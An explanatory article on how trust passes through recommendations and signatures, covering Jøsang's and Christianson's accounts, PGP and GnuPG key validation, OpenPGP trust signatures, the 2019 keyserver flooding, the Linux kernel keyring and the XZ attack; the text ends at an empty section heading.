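# How trust in information sources spreads and fades: from PGP's web of trust to AI agents

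## What is trust in a source, and can it be passed on?

Trusting an information source means being willing to accept what it provides without checking. Every day, people trust sources they know nothing about because someone else has signed, cited or recommended them, and programs do much the same when they install software or rank web pages. Computer scientists began writing explicit rules for this second-hand trust in the 1990s, as strangers started exchanging encryption keys and goods over the internet. The rules differ in how far trust can be passed on and how they handle disagreements between recommenders. AI agents, programs that search, read and act on a user's behalf, also have to decide whether to trust a source each time they open a page.

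*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Reliability trust is one person's estimate of how likely another is to do something on which the first person's welfare depends. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on them. Someone who thinks an old rope might snap will refuse to climb down it from a third-floor window in a fire drill, but will use it in a real fire despite the same doubts. Most methods for passing trust along estimate reliability and leave the decision, which also depends on the stakes, to whoever has to make it.

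### Three questions about one recommendation

Alice needs a garage. She does not know Carol, who runs one, but Bob, whom Alice trusts, vouches for Carol in an email. Alice might ask whether Bob really wrote the email, which is a question of authenticity. She might also ask whether Carol is good at repairing cars, which is a question of functional trust. Functional trust is confidence that a source is right, or does its job well, on a given matter. Finally, she might ask whether Bob can tell a good mechanic from a bad one, which is a question of referral trust, or trust in someone's judgement of other sources. A person may deserve one of these kinds of trust without the other. Bob may know little about repairing cars but know exactly who does it well, while Carol may be a good mechanic but recommend bad ones.

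A digital signature helps only with authenticity. The signer computes it from the message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message is unaltered and that the holder of the secret key signed it. This check depends on having the right public key. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), describes the danger in its manual, *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* (1994). In his example, an impostor named Charlie posts his own key under Alice's name. Charlie can then read letters meant for her, and people who check his forged signatures against the false key will accept them as hers. Zimmermann suggests that a mutual friend sign Alice's real key, but the friend vouches only for who owns the key. "Trusting a key is not the same as trusting the key's owner," he writes. A careful person could sign a sociopath's key without losing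 credibility, as long as the key really was the sociopath's.

Newer signing schemes come with the same disclaimer. Content Credentials, which camera makers and software firms can attach to images and video, record provenance, meaning where a piece of information came from and whose hands it passed through. According to C2PA (2025), the standards body behind them, a valid credential means that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that its signer is associated with a known list. C2PA does not judge whether the record is true. The largest registry of JavaScript software, npm, tells developers in *Generating provenance statements* that signed provenance links a package to its source code but does not guarantee that the code is harmless.

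An attack in May 2026 tested that warning. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's packages in six minutes. Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, the firm that detected the attack, reported that the attackers had hijacked access tokens and sent the malware out through TanStack's own release pipeline. The packages therefore carried valid attestations at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built. The standard's maintainers answered in SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) that users can catch some bad packages by insisting on an expected builder, and that a build platform which isolated its caches, as Level 3 requires, would have blocked the main route of attack. Insisting on an expected builder seems of little use when the attacker is inside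 the usual pipeline. The point about caches is stronger, but it implies that the packages were labelled Level 3 even though their build platform did not meet that level's requirements. A user who accepted the label was trusting the platform to meet them, and checking the signature could not justify that trust.

A citation shows that an author used a work, or at least wanted readers to know of it. Authors also cite papers to refute them, or to credit a dataset they have reservations about. *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) distinguishes reliance from trust. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol, whether she knows it or not. This reliance need not involve trust. Suppose Bob issues a security certificate for Alice's software based on tests that Carol ran. The tests are public, so Alice can rerun them if she has the skill, rather than take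 anyone's word for the results. An author who redoes a calculation before citing it is in the same position. Counting each citation as a vote of confidence therefore assumes a judgement that the citing author may never have made.

### The case against passing trust on

Suppose now that the email is genuine and Bob is honest. Does Alice trust Carol? She does if trust is transitive, meaning that whenever A trusts B and B trusts C, A trusts C. *Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) objects that this rule lets Bob add to Alice's trust assumptions without her consent, and sometimes without her knowledge. A later paper by Christianson gives the example of an attacker called Rob. Alice knows that Rob is an attacker, but if Bob decides to trust him, the rule makes Alice trust him too. Since people often keep quiet about whom they trust, she may find out only after the damage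 is done.

The exposure can grow quickly. Christianson imagines three authorities that vouch for public keys, with A at the top of a tree and B and C below it. Edwina, a client of B, wants the key of George, whom only C can vouch for. B has to trust A for the answer, and A has to trust C, so Edwina must assume that trust runs down the tree as well as up. She ends up trusting every authority in the tree to write to George, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair of clients.

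A second example involves no attacker. Carol services Bob's car superbly, and Bob recommends her to Alice in good faith. Bob does not realise that Carol gives his car such attention because she would like to go out with him. Alice therefore gets a worse deal than Bob, even though his trust in Carol is well placed and he has told Alice the truth.

Christianson also tries to prove that trust is transitive, to see where the proof breaks. He treats trust as a rule of inference, so that Alice trusts Bob on a subject if she believes whatever she thinks he has asserted about it. He splits this into two steps. Trust in Bob's honesty takes Alice from "Bob says so" to "Bob believes so", and trust in his competence takes her from "Bob believes so" to "it is so". Suppose Alice trusts Bob in both ways, Bob trusts Carol, and Alice hears Carol assert something. Alice reasons that Bob would have believed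 Carol if he had heard her. Since she trusts Bob's competence, she concludes that what he would have believed is true. The flaw is that her argument never uses the premise that Bob is honest, so it would work equally well if he were a liar.

An unused premise suggests that the argument is flawed, but a counterexample is needed to show where. Christianson adapts one from the 1997 work with Harbison. Carol holds the back-up key to Bob's data in the cloud and faces a shutdown while Bob is offline. She can broadcast the key, so that Bob keeps his access, or destroy it, so that nobody else gains any. Bob trusts her to follow his policy on this, which Alice does not know. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of digits. Bob will take this to mean that she has destroyed the key. Alice, reasoning as before, concludes that the string is the key. Bob has not lied, since he has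 said nothing to anyone, and Carol has served him faithfully, but Alice is still wrong. She assumed that Carol's words would mean the same thing to Bob as they did to her.

The counterexample refutes the unrestricted rule, but it works only because Bob stays silent and Alice guesses what he would think. Christianson himself suggests repairing the rule by limiting Alice's trust in Bob to what he tells her. Bob would then have to speak before anything could pass from Carol to Alice, which is very nearly the other side's starting point in the dispute.

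### The conditions under which trust can pass

In Jøsang's account, trust is "only conditionally transitive". One condition is that Bob tells Alice he trusts Carol, which makes his trust a recommendation. Another is that the purpose of the trust stays the same. If Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Carol to fix his car, it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Carol with either task.

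Jøsang's remaining condition is that every link in a trust chain (a series of endorsements that leads to the source being judged) must be referral trust, except the last, which must be functional trust. In a longer version of the example, Bob knows no mechanic himself but trusts Claire to know one, and Claire recommends Carol. Alice's trust in Bob and Bob's trust in Claire are referral trust, and only Claire's trust in Carol is functional. The last link may also cover a narrower matter than the earlier links, but not a wider one. Alice can therefore use a chain of people who know good mechanics to find someone to change a wheel, but she can't use a chain of people who know only about wheels to find someone to rebuild an engine.

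The standard view is now that trust can be passed on only under certain conditions. *LLM4Trust* (2026), a study of how well large language models evaluate trust, lists this conditional transitivity among the basic properties of trust, along with subjectivity and dependence on context.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "trust" means. A Columbia University lecture slide, *Transitive Trust*, states without restriction that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often unknowingly, and that the whole arrangement is only as secure as its weakest link. Its example is single sign-on, where one login opens many services. "Trust" here means exposure to harm, which Christianson would call reliance and would agree is transitive. There is a similar disagreement about PGP. Zimmermann's manual denies that trust is necessarily transferable. He trusts a gullible friend not to lie,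 and the friend trusts the President not to lie, but Zimmermann does not feel bound to trust the President. Yet Herald, Clarke and Christianson, in *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution*, count PGP among the systems that implicitly assume transitive trust. Both descriptions are partly right, because PGP leaves each user to decide whose signatures to accept, so referral trust does not spread by itself, but the user still depends on how carefully those signers checked the keys.

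Jøsang's conditions don't explain the garage example, which meets all of them. Bob made a recommendation, he based it on his own experience, and the subject was car repair throughout. Jøsang says elsewhere that reputation systems assume all members of a community should judge a service consistently, and that assumption fails here. Carol treats Bob and Alice differently, so Bob's experience is a poor guide to Alice's. His recommendation is still evidence, and it would be odd for Alice to ignore it, but she has reason to be less sure of the conclusion than Bob is.

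### Trust networks

Researchers usually draw trust as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The points are people, keys, documents or programs. Each arrow points from whoever trusts to whoever or whatever is trusted, and in a full version its label gives what the trust is about, what kind it is and how strong it is. An arrow in one direction doesn't imply one in the other, since Alice may trust Bob while Bob has no opinion of Alice. If Claire trusts Carol both to mend cars and to recommend other mechanics, Jøsang draws two arrows, one for each kind of trust.

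A trust root is a source or key that someone decides to trust and from which they derive all their other trust. In PGP the root is the user's own key, which the program accepts without proof, while users of Content Credentials start from a published list of approved certificate authorities. Without roots, a network contains only parties who vouch for one another. *Trust transitivity in social networks* offers some mathematical support for using roots. In its model of large random networks, the average trust between pairs of members vanishes unless a certain fraction of the links carry absolute trust, and at that fraction it jumps instead of rising smoothly. Absolute links are not quite the same as roots, but the result suggests that partial trust alone does not spread far.

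Discounting means giving a report less weight the less the listener trusts the reporter. If Alice hears about Carol through the chain of Bob and Claire, she can trust Carol at most as much as Claire does. Some systems also set a depth limit, which is the maximum number of steps in a chain.

Alice may also ask Bob and Claire separately about Carol, which gives her two chains to the same garage. Combining such reports into one judgement is called fusion. It goes wrong through double counting, when Alice treats reports that share an origin as independent. If Bob only knows of Carol through Claire, Alice has only one opinion. In the worst case the reports form a loop, with Alice trusting Carol because Bob does and Bob trusting Carol because Alice does. Jøsang therefore wants recommenders to base their own reports only on first-hand experience, and to pass on other people's recommendations unaltered.

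Evidence also loses weight as it ages, which is called time decay. Carol may have sold the garage since Bob last went there, for example. The loss can be gradual in rating systems but tends to be abrupt with signatures. A Content Credential without a trusted time stamp becomes invalid on the day its signer's certificate expires, even if the picture hasn't changed.

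## How does PGP decide whose key to accept?

PGP had no central authority to check who owned which key, so its users had to check keys for one another. Zimmermann (1992) explained how to do this in *PGP User's Guide* when he released version 2.0. Each user picks introducers, people whose signatures on other keys the user will accept as evidence. Users also collect signatures on their own keys and hand them out with the key, hoping that any stranger who receives it will trust at least one or two of the signers. Zimmermann expected these separate choices to produce a "decentralized fault-tolerant web of confidence for all public keys", now usually called the web of trust.

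He contrasted the idea with Privacy Enhanced Mail, a standard in which a hierarchy of authorities dictated whom to trust. He wrote in *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* that PGP was "for people who prefer to pack their own parachutes".

### Valid keys and trusted owners

PGP separates validity from owner trust. Validity is the conclusion that a key belongs to the person it names. Owner trust is the user's confidence in that person as an introducer, someone who vouches for other people's keys. PGP can calculate validity from signatures, but the user has to enter owner trust by hand. Alice may know that Blake's key is valid because she checked it in person, and still think he signs other people's keys carelessly. Owner trust is a narrow kind of referral trust, since it covers only how well someone checks keys. Zimmermann wanted users to rate introducers' competence as well as their integrity.

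GnuPG, a free program that follows PGP's design, offers four ratings for owner trust. *Validating other keys on your public keyring*, part of the GNU Privacy Handbook, defines them by how the owner signs keys. "Unknown" is the starting value, and "none" is for people known to sign improperly. "Marginal" is for someone who understands what a signature implies and checks keys properly before signing. "Full" means the person's signature is as good as the user's own. GnuPG displays owner trust and validity side by side, so "m/f" next to Blake's name means that Alice trusts him marginally and that his key is fully valid. GnuPG keeps the ratings private by storing them in a separate database and leaving them out when a user exports a key.

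Signing a key requires more certainty than using one. Zimmermann considers signatures from trusted introducers enough to use a key, but he tells users to sign it only if they know first-hand who owns it, for example because they have phoned the owner and read the key out. If Blake signed Chloe's key only because Dharma had signed it, PGP would count Dharma's judgement twice and have no way to detect the error.

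### Counting signatures

The calculation starts from the trust root and works outwards:

1. The user's own key is valid without proof.
2. Any key that the user has signed is valid.
3. Any other key is valid if it carries signatures from at least C introducers whom the user trusts fully, or at least M whom the user trusts marginally. A signature counts only if the introducer's own key is already valid.
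4. The program repeats step 3 with the newly valid keys until it finds no more or reaches the depth limit.

A key is marginally valid if it has at least one signature that counts, but too few to pass. A marginally valid key can't help validate other keys.

Users can change C and M, and higher values mean that more people would have to conspire to pass off a false key. The defaults are C = 1 and M = 2 in *PGP User's Guide, Volume II*, and C = 1 and M = 3 in the current GnuPG manual. Both programs limit chains to the same length. PGP allows up to four layers of introducers, and GnuPG allows up to five signatures, which is the number in a chain with four introducers.

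Zimmermann also describes the test as a weighted score. In *A Probabilistic Trust Model for GnuPG*, Jonczy, Wüthrich and Haenni write it as L = c/C + m/M, where c and m are the numbers of signatures that count from fully and marginally trusted introducers. A key is valid when L reaches 1. With C = 1, the score gives the same answer as separate counts because one full signature is enough. With a higher C, the answers can differ. If a user requires two full signatures or three marginal ones (C = 2, M = 3), a key with one full signature and two marginal ones fails both separate counts, but it passes with a score of 1/2 + 2/3, or about 1.17.

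### A worked example

The GNU Privacy Handbook applies the rule to seven people. Alice has signed Blake's and Dharma's keys. Blake has signed Chloe's key, and Dharma has signed Chloe's and Francis's. Chloe has signed Francis's and Elena's keys, and Elena has signed Geoff's. The example sets C = 1 and M = 2, with a depth limit of three. Only Alice's private ratings change during the example.

| Alice's ratings | Fully valid keys | Marginally valid keys |
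|---|---|---|
| Dharma full | Blake, Chloe, Dharma, Francis | none |
| Blake and Dharma marginal | Blake, Chloe, Dharma | Francis |
| Chloe and Dharma marginal | Blake, Dharma | Chloe, Francis |
| Blake, Chloe and Dharma marginal | Blake, Chloe, Dharma, Francis | Elena |
| Blake, Chloe and Elena full | Blake, Chloe, Dharma, Elena, Francis | none |

When Alice trusts Blake and Dharma marginally, Chloe's key has the two signatures it needs. Francis's key also carries two signatures, from Dharma and Chloe, but Alice has not rated Chloe, so only Dharma's counts.

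If Alice rates Chloe instead of Blake, Francis's key still doesn't pass. Chloe's key now has only one signature that counts, Dharma's, so it is only marginally valid and her signatures on other keys don't count. If Alice then gives Blake a marginal rating too, Chloe's key becomes valid and her signature on Francis's key starts to count. Francis's key then passes, even though Blake never signed it.

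In the last row, Alice fully trusts Elena, and Elena's key is valid. Geoff's key is still not valid, because it is four signatures away from Alice and the limit is three.

GnuPG's defaults would give different results. With M = 3, marginal ratings alone would validate nothing beyond the two keys Alice signed herself, since no key in the example has more than two signatures from other people. But with a depth limit of five, Geoff's key would pass in the last row. The mismatch confused at least one reader, who reported the example to GnuPG's bug tracker as an error. The reply was that the text was correct, if somewhat confusing.

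### Only validity travels

PGP's original rule does not pass trust along a chain. *max-cert-depth and "chains of trust" in GPG* (bezna, 2008), a user's question to a mailing list, gives an example. Suppose Alice fully trusts Bob, Bob fully trusts Charlie, and Charlie has signed Dale's key. Dale's key is still not valid for Alice, because Bob's rating of Charlie is in a private database on Bob's computer, where she can't see it. She can see that Bob signed Charlie's key, but that signature only identifies the key's owner and doesn't show whether Charlie has good judgement. Dale's key becomes valid for her only if she rates Charlie herself. The user wondered what a depth limit was for if trust never went further than one step.

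Shaw (2009), in *the "pgp" trust model*, answered much the same question from another user. Shaw, who co-wrote an earlier edition of OpenPGP, the standard that PGP and GnuPG share, describes a chain of people who each sign the next one's key: Alice, Baker, Charlie, David, Edgar and Gloria. Gloria's key is valid for Alice if the depth limit allows five signatures and Alice has given full owner trust to the four people in between. If she gives it to everyone but Charlie, his key is still valid because Baker signed it, but his signature on David's key no longer counts. The keys of David, Edgar and Gloria are then not valid, even though Alice has given David and Edgar full owner trust.

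The depth limit therefore applies to signatures. Gloria is five signatures away, so a limit of three would exclude her. If Alice signed Charlie's key herself, Gloria would be four signatures away, and a limit of four would be enough.

This largely answers Christianson's objection to transitive trust, since in classic PGP nobody becomes an introducer for Alice unless she says so. But it also means a lot of work for her. To use a chain of five signatures, she has to judge how carefully four people check keys, and she may have met only the first of them. Websites that trace a path between two keys can't make these judgments for her, because they have only the signatures.

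### Trust signatures

Rating everyone by hand is impractical in a large organisation where people come and go. PGP version 5 therefore introduced the trust signature, with which a user vouches for a key and also recommends its owner as an introducer. *RFC 9580* (Wouters, Huigens and colleagues), the 2024 edition of the OpenPGP standard, gives each trust signature two numbers and an optional limit on its scope.

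The level of a trust signature sets how far the recommendation reaches. Level 0 is an ordinary signature, which vouches only for who owns the key. Level 1 makes the owner a trusted introducer. Level 2 makes the owner a "meta introducer", who may appoint level 1 introducers. In general, a signature at level n allows its recipient to issue trust signatures at level n − 1. The amount, from 0 to 255, measures how strong the trust is. Values below 120 mean partial trust and values of 120 or more mean complete trust. The standard recommends that programs write 60 for partial trust and 120 for complete trust. The signer can also limit the scope by adding a pattern that names must match. For example, a company might accept its supplier's introducer only for email addresses at the supplier's own domain.

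The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* illustrates delegation with *The Three Musketeers*. Constance Bonacieux asks d'Artagnan for help and says she serves the Queen, and he needs to know whether this is true. The King has given the Queen's key a level 1 trust signature, and the Queen has signed Constance's key. When d'Artagnan gives the King's key a level 2 trust signature, the Queen becomes an introducer for him, and her signature makes Constance's key valid. Under the classic rule, he would have had to rate the Queen as well as the King.

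Here referral trust does pass from one person to another, under conditions close to Jøsang's. The King states his recommendation openly, it concerns the same task throughout, and the level limits how often others can pass it on. Shaw explains that the signer chooses how far trust extends, and each recipient can shorten that distance with their own depth limit. The level is stored in one byte, so it can go as high as 255, but GnuPG's default limit of five steps cuts off longer delegations for most users.

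Delegation also concentrates risk, because anyone who steals the King's secret key can appoint introducers whom d'Artagnan will accept, much as someone who breaks into a certificate authority can issue false certificates. Users who dislike this can switch GnuPG to its classic model. They can also avoid making trust signatures, since other people's trust signatures have no effect until the user has made one. Publishing a trust signature also reveals to everyone whom the signer trusts, but OpenPGP lets users mark a signature as local so that it stays on their own machine.

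### Probabilities instead of counts

Even under the classic rule, counting signatures can give strange results. Jonczy and colleagues point out that a key with two marginal signatures and a key with twenty are equally valid under PGP's defaults, although the evidence for the second is much better. More awkwardly, the order of introducers matters. Suppose two separate chains lead from Alice to Bob's key, each through two introducers. If Alice trusts the first introducer in each chain fully and the second marginally, both second introducers have valid keys, so Bob's key has two marginal signatures and counts as valid.

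If the marginally trusted introducer instead comes first in each chain and the fully trusted one second, the fully trusted introducer's key has only one marginal signature. That isn't enough to make the key valid, so its signature on Bob's key doesn't count. A hundred more chains of the same kind would not change the outcome, and it is hard to see why anyone would want a rule that works this way.

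As a remedy, Jonczy and colleagues propose giving each introducer a probability of being reliable and calculating the chance that at least one chain consists entirely of reliable introducers. In their example, A wants to know whether K's key is valid. The possible chains run through B and F, B and G, and C and G. The probabilities are 0.1 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.5 for F and 0.9 for G.

If G is reliable, K's key is connected to A if B or C is also reliable, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. If G is unreliable, only the chain through B and F is left, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.581. PGP rejects the key outright because G's own key has only one marginal signature. Under the probabilistic method, the key is a borderline case that would fall just short of the 0.6 threshold Jonczy and colleagues set in a demonstration.

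An exact calculation can take exponentially long in a large network, so a modified version of GnuPG estimated the answer from 2,000 random trials. The method also needs numbers that few users could supply confidently. A user would struggle to say whether a colleague's care in checking passports deserves 0.8 or 0.9.

### Trust as a flow

OpenPGP defines how to record a trust signature but not how programs should combine several of them. Walfield (2022), in *OpenPGP Web of Trust*, complains that PGP and GnuPG follow different, undocumented rules. The draft specifies the method used in Sequoia, a newer OpenPGP program, which treats trust as a flow through a network of pipes.

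The program treats each signature as a pipe whose capacity is its trust amount, so a chain carries only as much trust as its narrowest pipe. If Alice trusts Bob with an amount of 60 and Bob vouches for Carol's key with 120, then 60 reaches Carol. To accept a key fully, the program needs a total flow of 120 from the user's trust roots, and anything from 1 to 119 counts as partial. Two partly trusted introducers who each contribute 60 are therefore enough, as in PGP. GnuPG requires three, which Alice could match by giving each introducer 40.

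When several chains lead to the same key, Sequoia calculates the maximum flow, which is the most trust that can pass through the whole network without exceeding the capacity of any link. This prevents one form of double counting. Suppose Alice trusts Bob with 60, Bob appoints both Carol and Dave as introducers with 120 each, and both of them vouch for Ed with 120. Each chain could carry 60 on its own, but both use the link from Alice to Bob, which can carry only 60 in total. Ed therefore gets 60, not the 120 that adding the chains would give. For the same reason, false endorsements that all depend on one link can't contribute more than that link's capacity, however many there are.

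The levels make the calculation harder. Suppose Alice gives Bob a level 2 trust signature, Bob gives one to Carol, Carol gives one to Dave, and Dave gives one to Ed. Alice's signature lets Bob appoint only level 1 introducers, so Alice treats Carol as a level 1 introducer. Carol can vouch for Dave's key but can't make him an introducer, so Dave's signature on Ed's key has no effect for Alice. Sequoia reduces excessive grants like Bob's instead of discarding them.

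In a web of trust, a link may be usable after a short chain but not after a long one, whereas ordinary route-finding methods assume that a link is usable however it is reached. Sequoia therefore searches backwards from the key in question and prefers shorter chains, which are less likely to break a level limit. After finding a chain, it subtracts the capacity that the chain has used and searches again until no chain is left.

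In one of Walfield's examples, Alice gives Bob a trust level of 2 and a trust amount of 100, but Bob vouches directly for Ed with an amount of only 30. A longer chain from Bob through Carol and Dave to Ed could carry 100, but it requires level 3, so Alice can't use it. Ed's key therefore gets 30, a quarter of the 120 required for Alice to accept it.

Walfield treats the amounts as quantities of evidence, not probabilities. He argues that people reason badly about probability and that a probability of error poorly describes an adversary who makes no mistakes but lies when it is useful. This is a serious objection to the method of Jonczy and colleagues, which assumes that introducers fail at random and independently, because an attacker can sign honestly for years and then lie about an important key.

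In the flow model, however, trust doesn't weaken with distance. A chain of four completely trusted introducers delivers the full 120, the same as a chain with one. If each of the four had a 0.9 probability of being reliable, the probability that all of them were reliable would be about 0.66. Sequoia relies on the level limits to exclude long chains, so a key just inside the limit may receive full trust while a key one step further receives none.

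Neither method can detect whether apparently separate introducers are independent. If Bob has an old key and a new one and Alice trusts each with 60, anything he signs with both receives 120, which she never intended. Jonczy and colleagues raise the same problem for PGP, where one person can hold two keys and pose as two marginal introducers. Walfield adds a subtler case, in which two certification services both check identity by sending an email, so someone who can read the victim's mail could fool both. He suggests that signatures record how the signer checked the key, so that software could limit the combined weight of evidence of the same kind.

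### Certificate authorities and trust on first use

Web browsers check sites with X.509, a certificate system that Walfield describes as a subset of the web of trust. X.509 users mostly share a small set of trusted authorities, while each PGP user chooses their own roots. An X.509 certificate normally comes with its chain, so a browser only has to check that chain, but a PGP program has to search for chains and may need to combine several.

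X.509's counterpart to the level in a trust signature is the path length constraint, which an authority's certificate can carry. It sets the maximum number of intermediate authorities allowed between that certificate and the final one. A constraint of zero lets the authority certify websites or people but not create further authorities, which makes it equivalent to level 1 in OpenPGP. X.509 has no partial trust and does not add up evidence, so a chain either passes or fails.

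Trust on first use needs no introducers. The program stores the first key it sees for an address and warns the user if a different key appears later. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers, has long worked this way, and GnuPG offers the method as an option. By default, GnuPG treats a key accepted this way as marginally valid. The GnuPG manual warns that the guarantees are much weaker than the web of trust's, because the method only ensures that the link between key and address stays the same. If Charlie's false key for Alice arrives first, the program will store it and warn the user when Alice's real key appears.

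Trust on first use appeals because it needs almost no upkeep. According to the same manual, anecdotal evidence suggests that even security-conscious users seldom sign keys and rate introducers thoroughly, and instead improvise a form of trust on first use. An experimental GnuPG setting combines both methods by taking the higher of the two results, so marginal evidence from each still yields only marginal validity. Cautious users can also keep the warnings about changed keys without trusting a key more because it arrived first.

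## How have webs of trust fared in use?

A user can validate a stranger's PGP key only if a chain of signatures connects the user's own key to it. PGP users published their signatures on keyservers, public directories that anyone could search or add to, so researchers could measure how much of the network a typical user could reach.

### The public network

The usual measure of a web of trust is its strong set, the largest group of keys in which a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other. *kernel.org status* (Holschuh, 2011) quotes a February 2008 count in which 110,957 of 201,989 public keys were in the strong set, an average of about 6.3 signatures apart. The 25 best-connected keys all belonged to people involved with Debian, a version of Linux whose volunteers must join the web of trust to become members.

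*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) examined the keyserver database as it stood in December 2009. Of its 2.7 million keys, only 325,410 were in date, unrevoked and linked to another key by a signature. The core of the web, known as the strong set, contained 44,952 of these, or 14%.

The two counts are hard to reconcile, since the strong set is unlikely to have lost more than half its keys in under two years. Ulrich and colleagues excluded expired and revoked keys, but the earlier count may have included them. Holschuh took the 2008 figures from a web post summarising a report, so the 2009 figures are safer to rely on. The average distances are close, though, at 6.3 signatures in 2008 and 6.07 in 2009.

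Both averages exceed GnuPG's depth limit of five. Within that limit, the best-placed key could reach 40,100 others, but three quarters of keys could reach only about 30,500 or fewer. Most members of the strong set were therefore cut off from nearly a third of it. Ulrich and colleagues, whose figures these are, treat the best case as typical when they conclude that about 40,000 keys are reachable.

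Even those figures are upper limits, because they include chains regardless of whether users had rated the introducers along them. Most keys in the strong set had only one or two signatures, too few to pass GnuPG's test on marginal ratings alone, so each needed a signature from someone the user trusted fully.

Many people seem to have had their key signed and done nothing more. The German publisher Heise ran a service that signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of them were in the strong set. Signatures led to the remaining keys but not back from them, so other people could find chains to the owners of those keys, but the owners could find few chains to anyone else.

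The core was at least robust. When Ulrich and colleagues deleted the 240 best-connected keys, about 40,000 stayed connected. Most of the clusters of keys they found matched a top-level internet domain, such as a country's. With one of their two clustering methods, the signatures in about 40% of clusters dated from within 30 days of each other, as one would expect after a key-signing party, where people meet to check one another's identities. With the other method, only 12 to 14% did. They tentatively concluded that signing partly followed real social ties and that the web worked best over short distances, among people who signed often.

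### The keyserver flooding

Ulrich and colleagues also thought an attacker was unlikely to fool users with masses of false signatures, since PGP ignores signatures from people the user has not rated. The 2019 attack did not depend on anyone believing the signatures.

Most keyservers ran a program called SKS, which let anyone attach signatures to anyone else's key, copied each change to the other servers and never deleted a key. In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers used this to attack two well-known OpenPGP contributors, Daniel Kahn Gillmor and Robert J. Hansen, who described the attack in a public warning. Gillmor's *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* reports that his own key received about 55,000 bogus signatures, totaling 17 megabytes, and that Hansen's received more than twice that volume.

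GnuPG usually failed to import the flooded key. On a computer that already held the key, checking Gillmor's signature on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time, compared with well under one second normally. The failure to import was also a security problem, because a program that cannot refresh a key will not detect that the key's owner has revoked it.

The weakness was already known. Someone had put about 5,000 junk signatures on the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author, and a tool for doing this had been public for years. But it was hard to fix, because SKS servers could stay synchronised only if they all filtered keys in the same way.

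Gillmor recommended a new keyserver that leaves out other people's signatures on a key. This stops the flooding, but it also leaves out the signatures that make up the web of trust. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised people to stop using keyservers and adopt Web Key Directory, which fetches a key from the website of the owner's email domain. People who use it rely on whoever runs the domain and on the certificate authorities that vouch for the website.

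Ryabitsev (2019), in *Distributing kernel developer PGP keys via pgpkeys.git*, notes that many keyservers had already shut down before the flooding because SKS could not comply with European data protection law. People had little motivation to fix the rest, since they had come to see the web of trust as obsolete. The attack then scared users away from the remaining servers, whose data went stale. OpenPGP still supports signatures on other people's keys, but the public directory that let strangers find them had largely stopped working.

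### The Linux kernel's keyring

In December 2025, the security researcher Peter Gutmann asked on a mailing list whether anything actually used the "cobweb of trust". Someone suggested Debian in reply, and Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel.

The kernel's developers built their web after attackers broke into kernel.org, which distributes the code, in 2011. According to Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, the site's administrators have since assumed that any of their machines could be compromised at any time, and want users to trust the developers who sign the code rather than the machines. One developer worried that people who could not attend the kernel summit would be left out of the web. Holschuh suggested that those people look for a nearby Debian developer.

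Abandoning their web when the keyservers failed would have forced the kernel developers to trust kernel.org's servers again. Ryabitsev, who manages these systems for the Linux Foundation, instead put the developers' keys in a repository that anyone can copy. He removes signatures made by keys outside the repository, which keeps the web intact and prevents a flood of outside signatures. In 2025 the repository held 602 valid keys, all within five steps of the key of Linus Torvalds, the head maintainer.

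A reader of the Linux news site LWN thought this was circular, because someone who took over kernel.org could forge every developer's key, sign the forgeries with one another and publish the result as the genuine web. Corbet (2019) replied in *Maintaining the kernel's web of trust* that the trust root is Torvalds's key, not the repository, and that users can get his key elsewhere. An attacker without his secret key cannot forge a chain that starts from it. This is a good answer for anyone who gets the key elsewhere, but a newcomer who downloads everything from kernel.org is still exposed.

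Accounts of the entry rule differ. *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, kernel.org's own instructions, requires at least one signature from someone already in the repository. The rule was the same in early 2026 and after the kernel meetings that October. It guarantees each new key a path to Torvalds, because the signer's key already has one. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a 2026 progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation branch developing a replacement, says that two kernel developers must sign each key. Kernel.org is the better authority on its own rule. A trust map for people with kernel.org accounts also treats a direct signature from any of six senior developers as sufficient, though not every developer needs one.

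The kernel's entry rule is looser than PGP's test for validity because it requires only one signature, and nobody has to rate how carefully the signer checks keys. Kernel.org tells users to give full owner trust to Torvalds, but this validates only the keys he has signed himself. To trust other keys, a user must rate more developers, accept the keys on first use or rely on Ryabitsev's judgement in admitting them. In practice, Ryabitsev acts as a curator, a role that PGP's inventor designed the system to do without.

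Keys in the repository expire, but the endorsements behind them do not weaken with age. A developer can extend a key's expiry date as often as they like without having it signed again. An extension shows that the owner still controls the key, but not that the people who signed it would still do so.

### XZ

Even a perfect identity check would not have shown whether to trust the developer behind the attack on XZ, a widely used compression tool for Linux. According to LF Decentralized Trust, the developer was fictitious and most likely created by a state. The attacker took two years to become a maintainer, and the malware that followed nearly spread on an enormous scale.

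The attacker earned a reputation for useful work, and the resulting trust gave them the access they needed for the attack. A good record is evidence of how someone has behaved so far, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do with more power, especially if they behaved well to get that power. An attack takes more time and resources if a project makes newcomers wait longer, but a state has the resources to wait.

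A web of trust might have made the deception harder. If XZ had required signatures from developers who had met the newcomer, someone would have had to show up in person with identity papers. That would deter a lone attacker who wants to stay hidden. But a government can send a real person with a real passport, and developers who checked it would be right to sign that person's key.

### The proposed replacement

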